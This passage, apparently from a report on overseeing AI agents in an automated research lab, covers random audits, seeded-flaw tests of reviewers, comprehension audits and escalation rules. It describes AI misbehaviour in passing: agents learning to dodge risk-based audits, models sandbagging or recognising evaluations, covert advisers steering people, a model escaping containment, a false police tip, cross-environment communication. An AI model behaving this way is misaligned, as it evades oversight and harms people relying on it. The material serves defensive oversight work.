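The lab can also learn whether its other checks work. Chan and colleagues suggest recording, for randomly selected outputs, what review each one received, how serious any defect was and when someone found it. If runs that an AI reviewer cleared have as many defects as runs it didn't review, the AI reviewer is adding little. However, the methods used to find defects may catch human errors better than AI ones, which weakens the comparison.

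### Where sampling fails

Sampling is a poor defence against a single catastrophe, which a laboratory has to prevent by stopping the dangerous experiment before it starts. If one experiment in 10,000 is dangerous, a random audit of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and the laboratory would have to audit 9,500 to have a 95% chance.

Audits also find faults only after the harm is done. If auditors read a random share *q* of all runs, they catch the first faulty one after an average of 1/*q* faulty runs. This average is the same however common the fault is, though a rare fault takes longer to reach it. The plan's 60 audits cover one in 163 programme runs, so auditors would catch the first faulty run after about 163 faulty runs on average if they spot every fault, or 233 if they spot 70%. Random audits therefore suit faults that the lab could tolerate a few hundred times, such as a misreported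 score, but not leaks of personal data.

Faults often cluster, because the agents in a programme share instructions and code. Suppose a misunderstanding spoils half the runs in one of the week's 20 programmes. Reading three runs from every programme would reveal it 87.5% of the time. Auditors might prefer to read 15 runs from each of four programmes, since they would have fewer projects to learn about, but then they would have only a 20% chance of choosing the right programme. Stevenson measures this loss with the design effect:

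*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of audits in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs in a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, reading 15 runs from each programme gives a *D* of 3.8, so the 60 audits give about as much information as 16 independent ones. Reading three from each gives a *D* of 1.4, and the 60 audits then give about as much information as 43 independent ones.

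Spreading the sample does not help if all the agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses. A single update could introduce the same fault in every programme, which is another reason to discount audits from before the update. Auditors that rely on AI may have the same problem. If an auditor spots 70% of faults and misses the rest at random, a larger sample makes up for the misses. But if the missed faults are of kinds it never recognises, even reading all 10,000 records would not reveal them. The lab should have a person or a different model carry out some of the audits.

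Finally, agents may behave differently when they expect an audit. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. Auditing finished work has an advantage over staging a test because the run was real and nobody had selected it when it took place. Agents could still learn which features attract risk-based audits and avoid those features. They cannot avoid a random draw this way, so the random share of audits is worth keeping even in months when it finds nothing.

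### What a finding should trigger

A single fault is weak evidence about the overall fault rate. If one of the 60 random audits finds a fault, the best estimate is that 163 programme runs that week were faulty, but the 95% interval is about four to 880. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about disease surveys designed to detect a particular rate. If every test is negative, the true rate is probably below that threshold, but one positive test does not show that the true rate is above it.

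The lab should therefore correct the faulty run, trace the work that relied on it and look for more faults, starting with the same programme because faults cluster. Twenty-nine more random audits there would take just over seven hours, slightly more than the time the lab has that week for audits chosen by risk. If none of them finds a fault, the fault rate in that programme is probably below 10%.

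| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A slip in the record that changes no result | Add a correction and count it |
| One fault that changes a result | Put the run and any work that depends on it on hold, and audit 29 more runs from the programme |
| A second fault of the same kind in that programme | Put the whole programme on hold, and audit other programmes that share its code or model version |
| The same fault in two programmes | Stop new launches by that model version |
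| Any sign of serious harm, or an agent altering records | Stop the programme immediately, without waiting for more audits |

The lab should set these responses before anyone is waiting for a particular result. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar escalation, in which a failed audit pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal.

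Before releasing a programme from hold, the named person should see an explanation of the fault and a new random sample of runs made after the repair. Rechecking only the failed runs is not enough, because the agent could fix those runs without fixing the cause.

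## Testing whether human approval is a real judgement

Only a named person can release a programme from hold, and the hardest cases in the approval queue go to people. Neither safeguard works if the person approves something they have not understood. Suppose a reviewer at the example lab opens the plan for a 500-run programme, reads the AI reviewer's favourable summary and approves the plan after two minutes. The record will show a valid approval by a qualified person, and only the time stamp will distinguish it from a careful approval.

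### How often experts follow an agent

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far experts let an AI agent make their decisions. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out cause and effect. The participants spent about an hour analysing data with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped members of a fictional farm cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

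The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The coin flip also served as the control. People who ignored the agent would have matched its preference half the time, but participants matched it 86% of the time. If *d* is the share of decisions determined by the agent's preference, and nobody chose an option merely to oppose the agent, then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, so *d* is 72%. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

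Most participants did not report this influence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 凤凰网 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The agent may have improved the work, since serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the second group consisted of only 11 people who had chosen to work without AI. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

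The result still matters to a laboratory because copies of one model may all choose the same option, whereas coin flips would split about evenly between the options. If six reviewers each defer to that model, they would appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

People also follow advice towards options that are clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. AI advisers that secretly aimed to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called these advisers helpful. The experiment used everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, so the result may not carry over to experts judging work in their own field.

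### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it properly. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skill protects reviewers only partly. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the assistance than without it.

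Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, because operators who rarely do the work lose the skills they need when the machine fails. Bodkin and colleagues connect this argument to an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster on average. Reviewers who never run experiments may similarly lose the ability to recognise a bad one.

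In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is a good reason to put one person's name on each approval, but the name creates accountability only if someone may later ask that person to explain the decision.

Asking reviewers whether they pay attention is not enough to establish that their approval is a real judgement. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of surveyed software practitioners reported paying close attention to agents' permission requests, but the study also found that people tend to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, since an approval step does not guarantee either.

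### Planting faults for reviewers to find

In a seeded flaw test, testers plant known faults in the work and count how many the reviewers catch, to check whether their approval is a real judgement. Other fields already require such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto the live X-ray pictures that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories in the United States must analyse samples whose results the test organiser knows but does not disclose, and face sanctions if they fail.

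Airport screeners do not know which bag is the test, so their results reflect everyday attention. Laboratory staff usually know which samples are the test, so their results mainly show whether they can do the analysis. An automated laboratory needs the airport kind of test, because its reviewers can probably spot most faults when they look hard but may not always look that hard.

AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way. Apollo Research planted failures in real records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review would miss. Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo, point out that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

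The example lab could run its own test in five steps:

1. Someone outside the review team copies a real, sound proposal and adds one fault.
2. That person writes down the fault, its severity and what counts as catching it, in a file the reviewers cannot open.
3. A second expert confirms that a careful reviewer could find the fault in 15 minutes and that the rest of the proposal is sound.
4. The approval queue presents the case like any other.
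5. The reviewer learns that it was a test immediately after deciding.

The file might contain these entries:

| What the tester planted | What counts as a correct decision | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The training data include the final test questions | Refusing, or asking about the overlap | Serious |
| The plan lets another team use a model trained on hacking material | Refusing, or removing the permission | Serious |
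| The expected result covers every possible score | Returning the form | Minor |
| Nothing: the plan is unusual but sound | Approving it | None |

A refusal for an unrelated reason should not count as a catch. The sound cases are necessary because a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The lab can also test whether reviewers treat agents' work differently. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Similarly, the lab could plant the same fault in two proposals, one under a researcher's name and one under an agent's.

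### Miss rates and override rates

The miss rate, the share of planted faults that get through, depends heavily on how AI monitors and people work together. Suppose monitors catch 80% of faults, and people recognise 70% of the faults they see. If people see only what the monitors flag, together they stop 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of faults and miss 44%. If people check every case, a fault gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. A laboratory should therefore plant faults throughout the agents' work, including places where no monitor will flag them.

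The override rate applies to recommendations. For reserved decisions, Pistillo and colleagues propose giving people deliberately flawed proposals from agents and measuring how often they reject them. A laboratory should compare this rate with how often the same people reject sound proposals. Reviewers who reject 60% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones are using judgement. If they reject 30% of each, they are doing no better than chance at telling them apart.

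To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about this many planted faults:

*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *e*²

With a miss rate near 30% and a margin of ten points, *n* is about 81. The example lab could plant two faults a day among its 40 individually approved experiments and have 80 results in eight weeks. If reviewers missed 24 of the 80 faults, the true miss rate would probably lie between 21% and 41%. Reviewing the planted faults would take half an hour a day, plus the time to prepare them.

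The figures for individual reviewers would be much less certain because each would have seen only about 13 planted faults, too few to rank the six fairly. Reserved decisions are even harder to test because they are rare and take six hours each to prepare. If the lab planted one flawed proposal a month and people rejected all 12 in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

### Keeping planted faults harmless

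An airport test is safe because the weapon exists only in the picture. A laboratory can make its tests similarly safe by ensuring that approving a planted experiment never starts it. The software that launches experiments should keep a list of the test cases, hidden from reviewers and agents, and block them from running. Planted code should stay in a separate copy of the program. The tester should describe dangerous material without including any.

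The lab should mark the case as a test in the record once the reviewer has decided, so that no agent later builds on it. If a reviewer reports a planted fault as an emergency, someone who knows about the test must be available to say so before the lab stops real work. The lab should also suspend testing when reviewers approach their workload limits.

These tests probably make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can also plant only the faults they think of, and agents may make mistakes nobody expected. A miss rate of 30% in a test is therefore best treated as a minimum.

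### Comprehension audits

A seeded flaw test shows whether a reviewer caught a fault, but not whether anyone understands the work that passed. To test understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The audit covers a "contribution", meaning any work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, so at the example lab it could be a whole research programme.

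Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or show signs of careless review. They read the plans, code and results before telling the team. If they chose the contribution at random, or the reading doesn't satisfy them that people understood the work, they call a meeting at short notice so the team has little time to study. Otherwise they can close the case without a meeting. A team that doesn't meet within the time limit goes on hold until it does.

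The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after completing the work. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but must ask questions and judge answers from their own understanding.

The team needs a different depth of understanding for each subject:

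| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the research process | Someone can explain the details and the reasons for each choice |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Someone has examined them with proper care |
| Limited | What happens inside a model, and why it behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole understands |

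The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. No single person has to know everything, but at least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important point. If that person has left, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the remaining team members get two months to regain the knowledge when the system is important.

A team passes, passes conditionally or fails. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough to fail a team. A failure pauses releases that depend on the work and makes a senior executive responsible for the repair. Bodkin and colleagues say the result must not affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear punishment will hide what they don't know.

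The team can correct the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could learn the answers before a second one. It can still order a new audit by different auditors.

### A team that misunderstood its own software

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional team of five that built software for testing different ways to fine-tune a model. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every code change at normal speed. The software gives each run a combined score for accuracy, passing earlier tests and safety, then automatically sends the best model to other teams.

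The team leader explains the design well, including why the team uses a combined score. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader answers that the software excludes it. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague opens it and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

Suppose three completed runs received these scores, and a fourth run stopped after its accuracy test:

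| Run | Accuracy | Earlier tests | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 90 | 96 | 88 |
| 2 | 80 | 92 | 92 | 88 |
| 3 | 82 | 88 | 94 | 88 |
| 4, stopped early | 83 | 90 (filled in) | 94 (filled in) | 89 |

The software would choose run 4, although nobody had tested that model for safety. In the fictional case, the auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and nobody in the room knows.

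The team passes the design part of the audit but fails the part on how its code behaves, so it fails overall. The software may not forward any more models until the team finds out whether the software ever forwarded an unfinished one, corrects the scoring, and shows that it now understands the code. The team answered the first question about early stopping confidently, and only the follow-up revealed the gap in its understanding, so a written questionnaire would probably have missed it.

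### Objections to comprehension audits

An obvious objection is the time audits take. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. Each audit would take auditors about 45 hours, or 30% of the example lab's weekly review time. One audit a month would use about 7% of the lab's review time and cover roughly one programme in 87. Bodkin and colleagues think audits are worth the time at leading AI companies but accept that smaller organisations may struggle. Smaller laboratories could try a shorter version, in which a colleague asks an approver the next day what the experiment will do and what would have led them to refuse it.

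People may also rehearse their answers. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can discount answers that sound prepared. Rehearsal has some benefit, since someone who studies the code to pass an audit ends up understanding it. But the audit is supposed to establish what people knew when they approved the work, and facts they learned afterwards could hide that.

A more serious objection is that a team can fully understand a dangerous experiment and run it anyway. Bodkin and colleagues also deliberately let teams pass despite poor scientific judgement. In their second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd result and can't justify doing so, but the team passes because the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audits provide an early warning and a brake, and complement other safety measures.

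That reply is reasonable, but a comprehension audit may not show whether reviewers reached their decisions independently. Participants in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues remembered most of their decisions accurately and could defend them with good arguments, many of which came from the agent. They might well have passed such an audit. Laboratories therefore also need to check independence, for example by having reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Reviewers may still change their decisions after seeing it, but the written record would show how often they do.

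Outside auditors need months of access to code, internal documents and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access may also hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

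No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, so all these replies are predictions. A pilot could measure the cost and test whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. If it found few gaps in understanding, staff might understand their work, or the audits might be failing to detect ignorance.

### Measures a manager can watch

Between tests, a manager can follow figures that the approval queue already records:

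| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | A sudden fall | A reviewer can keep the figure up by leaving forms open unread |
| Refusal rate | Almost no refusals | Agents may be filing better proposals, and reviewers can raise the rate by refusing harmless ones |
| Questions to agents | Long runs of approvals without any | A clear declaration may need none, and reviewers can ask the same routine question every time |
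| Written reasons | Phrases copied from the AI reviewer | A reviewer may have checked the point and agreed, or may reword a reason without checking it |
| Agreement between two reviewers | Perfect agreement | Both may be right, or both may have followed the same AI summary |

Managers should use these figures to decide where to look, and not set targets for them. Bodkin and colleagues also treat falling review activity as a reason to investigate, and warn that steady activity is not evidence of understanding. In their fictional case, every code change had gone through a normal review.

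Suppose refusals at the example lab fall from 10% of individually reviewed experiments to 4%. If the proposals are no better than before, then of every 100 experiments, reviewers are now approving six that they would once have refused, or one in 16 of those they approve. The manager could give 48 recently approved cases to a careful second reviewer who cannot see the first decision or the AI's recommendation, which would take 12 hours. If the original reviewers have become less strict, the second reviewer should refuse about three of the 48, and the chance of refusing none is less than 5%.

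## Escalating unexpected results to people who can decide

Even with careful review, some approved experiments will produce results that nobody foresaw. An unexpected capability result is evidence that a model can do something potentially harmful that the approved plan and earlier tests gave no reason to expect. For example, a model trained to summarise chemistry papers might give competent advice on making a nerve agent. The first person to notice may be a junior researcher with no power to stop the work. Escalation means reporting the result to someone who has that power, while the experiment stays on hold.

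### What should set off an alarm

A researcher who sees a surprisingly good score may want to celebrate it, not report it. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance what puts an experiment on hold. The example lab could use four triggers:

| Trigger | Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A score outside the declared range | Hold if the score is far outside, in either direction | A dangerous ability that the experiment doesn't measure |
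| A jump over the previous model | Hold if the success rate on a safety test is ten percentage points above that of the last version a person assessed | An ability that no test covers |
| Success at a task on a danger list | Hold after one success | Tasks that nobody thought to list |
| An action outside the permitted environment | Hold after any connection or message to a place the approval doesn't name | Harmful use of permitted tools |

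The rule on jumps uses the last version a person assessed as its baseline because ability can grow through steps that each look unremarkable, as model size can in a long programme.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful starting point for a danger list. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, one definition of Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

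A laboratory that waited for a result like that would find out too late, so its list should include easier tasks of the same kind, such as finding one flaw in a practice program. The delay is worse for AI research, where one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The model must keep up that pace for several months to meet the criterion, so nobody could confirm it until months after it began.

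Low scores also matter because a model may be "sandbagging", which OpenAI warns can make its test results differ significantly from what it does under real conditions. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who can't overcome this should assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### False alarms and misses

Agents at the example lab declare a range that should contain the result 90% of the time. Even if every range is accurate, about 200 of the 2,000 daily results will fall outside by chance, and the team can review only 120. The lab therefore has to flag only results further outside the range and accept that it will miss more real surprises.

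The table below assumes that results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and gives distances from the expected value in standard deviations. For run 212, whose declared range was 71–75%, one standard deviation is about 1.2 points. A "real surprise" is a change that raises the expected score by three standard deviations, which would move run 212's expected score from 73% to about 76.6%.

| Alarm distance in standard deviations | Scores that run 212 could get without an alarm | False alarms a day | Real surprises missed |
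|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (the declared range) | 71–75% | 200 | 9% |
| 2 | 70.6–75.4% | 91 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 70–76% | 25 | 31% |
| 3 | 69.4–76.6% | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 68.1–77.9% | One every eight days | 84% |

The lab could set the alarm at two standard deviations for its 40 individually approved experiments, which carry more risk, and at three for the other 1,960. That would produce about seven false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take roughly half of the team's daily time for audits chosen by risk.

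These figures depend heavily on the agents declaring accurate ranges. If results vary 1.5 times as much as agents declare, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off as often as one set at two should. False alarms among the 1,960 would then rise from five a day to 89. The lab should calculate the spread from past results instead of relying on the agents' estimates.

Most alarms will be false even with good settings, because real surprises are rare. If one of the 1,960 runs each day is a real surprise, the alarm will catch it half the time, and reviewers will see more than ten false alarms for every real one. Reviewers could easily start dismissing alarms out of habit, so testers should plant a few convincing surprises as part of the seeded flaw tests.

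That tolerance does not apply to tasks on the danger list. A single success at one of them is enough for a hold, because missing one working cyberattack could do more harm than hundreds of false alarms. A single action outside the permitted environment is also enough.

### From hold to release

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If they don't act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold | Launch software | One minute | The duty reviewer stops the job by hand |
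| First human look | Duty reviewer | 15 minutes | The deputy gets another 15, then software holds the whole programme |
| Technical confirmation | A researcher from outside the programme | One working day | The hold continues and the decision-maker assigns someone else |
| Decision | Head of research risk | One more working day | The deputy decides |
| Release | Whoever made the decision | Once the programme meets the conditions | The hold continues |

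The duty reviewer first confirms that the job has stopped, then checks whether anything has left the laboratory. If a score is outside its range for an obvious reason, such as a typing error in the declaration, the duty reviewer can release the run. Every other hold goes to the next step.

To find out whether the result is real, the researcher repeats the test from a different random starting point, looks for test answers in the training data, and checks the scoring program. The researcher should do this in an isolated environment, because each repeat gives the model another chance to do whatever caused the alarm.

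The head of research risk then has several choices:

- release the run unchanged;
- release it with tighter limits on data, compute or access;
- allow a small experiment under stricter security to learn more;
- end the run and lock or delete the models it produced;
- extend the hold to other work.

The decision-maker should have the authority to stop the laboratory's most expensive run and should not be waiting for its result, which rules out the researcher responsible for the programme.

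Suppose that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a small model trained to explain error messages finds a flaw in a practice program on the danger list. Software stops the run and wakes the duty reviewer, who confirms by 2:25 that the job has stopped and nothing has left the cluster. On Monday, a researcher from another programme repeats the test. The model finds the flaw in four of five attempts, and the solution was not in its training data. On Tuesday, the head of research risk locks the model, pauses three other programmes that use the same data, and allows one small experiment to identify which data caused the change. The original programme resumes nine days later without those data.

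Agents run experiments on nights and weekends, so escalation has to work then too. A team that works eight hours a day, five days a week, is absent for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If one of the six reviewers is on call each week and another is the deputy, each reviewer is on duty two weeks in six. To make this bearable, only alarms about the danger list or outside actions should wake anyone. The others can wait until morning because the software has already stopped those runs.

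OpenAI's 30-minute rule differs slightly because staff can try to show that a flag is false before they pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams together. The example lab can pause first because most of its runs are small and can restart from a saved copy. A company training a model on thousands of processors loses more by stopping, although waiting is also riskier for it.

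### Rules set before the result

Clinical trials have long had rules for stopping early. A data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians independent of the trial, examines the results while the trial is running. Before the trial starts, the board and the researchers agree on what evidence of harm, benefit or futility would justify stopping.

In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped two drugs for irregular heartbeats on its board's recommendation. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs widely because they believed the drugs saved lives.

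The rules also account for repeated looks at the data. If researchers test a useless drug's results five times and stop as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 14% chance of stopping for an effect that doesn't exist. Many trials therefore require much stronger evidence at the early looks, such as a result that chance alone would produce less than 0.1% of the time. A laboratory that tests a model at every stage of training also has a higher chance of a false positive.

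Like the boards that monitor clinical trials, laboratories can set thresholds in advance and have independent people review results, but they can't work at the same pace. A board may meet only every few months, and it knows which outcomes to watch. A laboratory can't list every ability that might appear, so it also needs people who can respond to alarms its rules don't cover. When a board thinks a trial should stop, it usually makes a recommendation and the trial's sponsor decides. Patients may keep taking the drug in the meantime, whereas a laboratory can keep an experiment on hold until people decide.

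OpenAI also separates advice from decisions. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the process. But the advisory group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so it is less independent than a trial's monitoring board.

### How escalation has gone at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after staff using it internally observed failures that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access only after it had built new tests from those failures, begun monitoring whole sequences of actions, and given users more control.

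OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence about Astra, without waiting for proof. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. After the attack, staff also reviewed the paused jobs one by one, letting some resume under new controls and requiring changes to others. Safety and alignment jobs were the first to move to more secure environments.

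OpenAI continued some Astra training under the strictest security, although the 2025 framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI followed that rule depends on whether preliminary evidence counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new security was adequate. A laboratory that sets a threshold in advance therefore also has to decide how much evidence that it has been reached is enough to act on.

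A second pause followed on September 20, when a research model that should have worked offline reached a public chatbot service. This was the run that continued for two and a half hours after a person saw the alert, which monitoring had raised within 15 minutes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the automatic shutdown failed and someone eventually stopped the run by hand.

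A duty reviewer who checked at once that the job had stopped, and who could stop it without asking anyone, would have been a better safeguard than faster detection, which would have made little difference. Laboratories should also rehearse the whole sequence, for example by raising a planned false alarm every month and timing how long a harmless job takes to stop.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, every other run that relied on it was in doubt. Pausing all work that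 relies on a failed assumption is a good rule, but a laboratory can apply it only if it has written its assumptions down.

OpenAI required itself to verify the repair and complete more adversarial testing before resuming. Work restarted on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The model involved did not return to training, and OpenAI instead planned a new run with better alignment. By November, a job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that its model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

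### The false tip in Philadelphia

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted an invented eyewitness account. No one at Anthropic noticed until September 28, 72 days later, when the company found the incident in its own logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

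The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

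Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. An alarm triggered by broken instructions might therefore not have gone off. The example lab's rule would have caught the tip because it covers any message to a place the approval doesn't name. That rule would be useless for an experiment that needs the open web, because almost every action would set it off. Such an experiment could use a narrower trigger, such as any attempt to send text to a person or an organisation.

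The Philadelphia tip came late on a Saturday, and OpenAI's September incident happened on a Sunday. A weekend rota might have shortened OpenAI's response, but it would not have helped with the tip because no alarm went off.

### Five thousand flags at once

A bad software update could raise thousands of urgent flags in a night. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read 50 flags a week. At that rate, reading 5,000 would take 100 weeks. The company could move more people to the task in an emergency, but it would need 100 times as many to finish within a week. The example lab's six reviewers would need 42 working days to review all 5,000 flags in full, or 14 to give each a five-minute first look, even if they did nothing else.

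Sampling does not solve this problem. If reviewers read 59 of the 5,000 flags at random and all prove harmless, up to 5% of the flags, or 250, could still be serious. That may be acceptable for misreported scores but not for attacks on other people's computers.

The laboratory should stop the source of the flags before trying to read them, because a flag on a live run may concern harm that is still spreading, while one on a paused run can usually wait. The example lab could set its limit at the number of first looks its staff can complete in an hour, which is 72 with all six reviewers working and 12 at night with one. If the number of urgent flags waiting on live runs exceeds this limit, software should pause every run by the model version responsible for most of them.

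Reviewers can then use software to group the flags by cause. If 5,000 flags come from 30 causes, reviewers can read three from each, 90 in total, in less than a day. The software may group unrelated flags together, so reviewers should pick the three at random and leave a group on hold if those three don't match.

### Who may stop an experiment

It should be easier to stop work than to restart it. At the example lab, anyone on the staff should be able to put a run on hold, but only the people named in the escalation path should be able to release it. Mistaken holds would add little work for the duty reviewer. If each of 25 researchers wrongly stopped one run a month, the reviewer would have about one extra case each working day.

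Whether agents should be allowed to stop other agents is harder to settle. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and at night an agent can react long before a person wakes up. But agents can also make mistakes in large numbers. If one wrongly stopped 1% of the example lab's runs, that would add 20 first looks a day, which would take 100 minutes. An agent might also stop another agent's run to free processors for its own.

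The example lab could let an agent pause a run but not delete or restart it. Each pause should alert a person and include the agent's reason, and an agent that raises too many false alarms should need human confirmation to pause runs. No agent should be able to pause an AI monitor. An agent's failure to stop another is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had communicated across training environments that should have been isolated, so a laboratory can't assume that its agents act independently.

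Staff who are allowed to raise an alarm also need protection when they do, because an engineer who halts a major training run may cost the company a great deal of money and turn out to be wrong. At OpenAI, any employee may flag suspected misalignment, and staff who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. That route is of little use if senior leadership made the decision, so a laboratory should also let staff go to a board member or an outside adviser. It should promise in writing not to penalise anyone for an honest false alarm.

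California's SB 53, signed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher in another role who notices something alarming may have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

### Investigating what happened

Once the hold is in place, somebody has to find out why the result surprised everyone. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) sets out how the company tracks and investigates such cases. Its safety and alignment teams assign each one to a track, as Fried and Sabin describe:

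| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, possibly with an early notice |

These time limits apply to public disclosure, and the example lab must decide much sooner whether to stop or continue. But a deadline keeps a minor case from being put off. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework dated from the previous October, about 11 months earlier.

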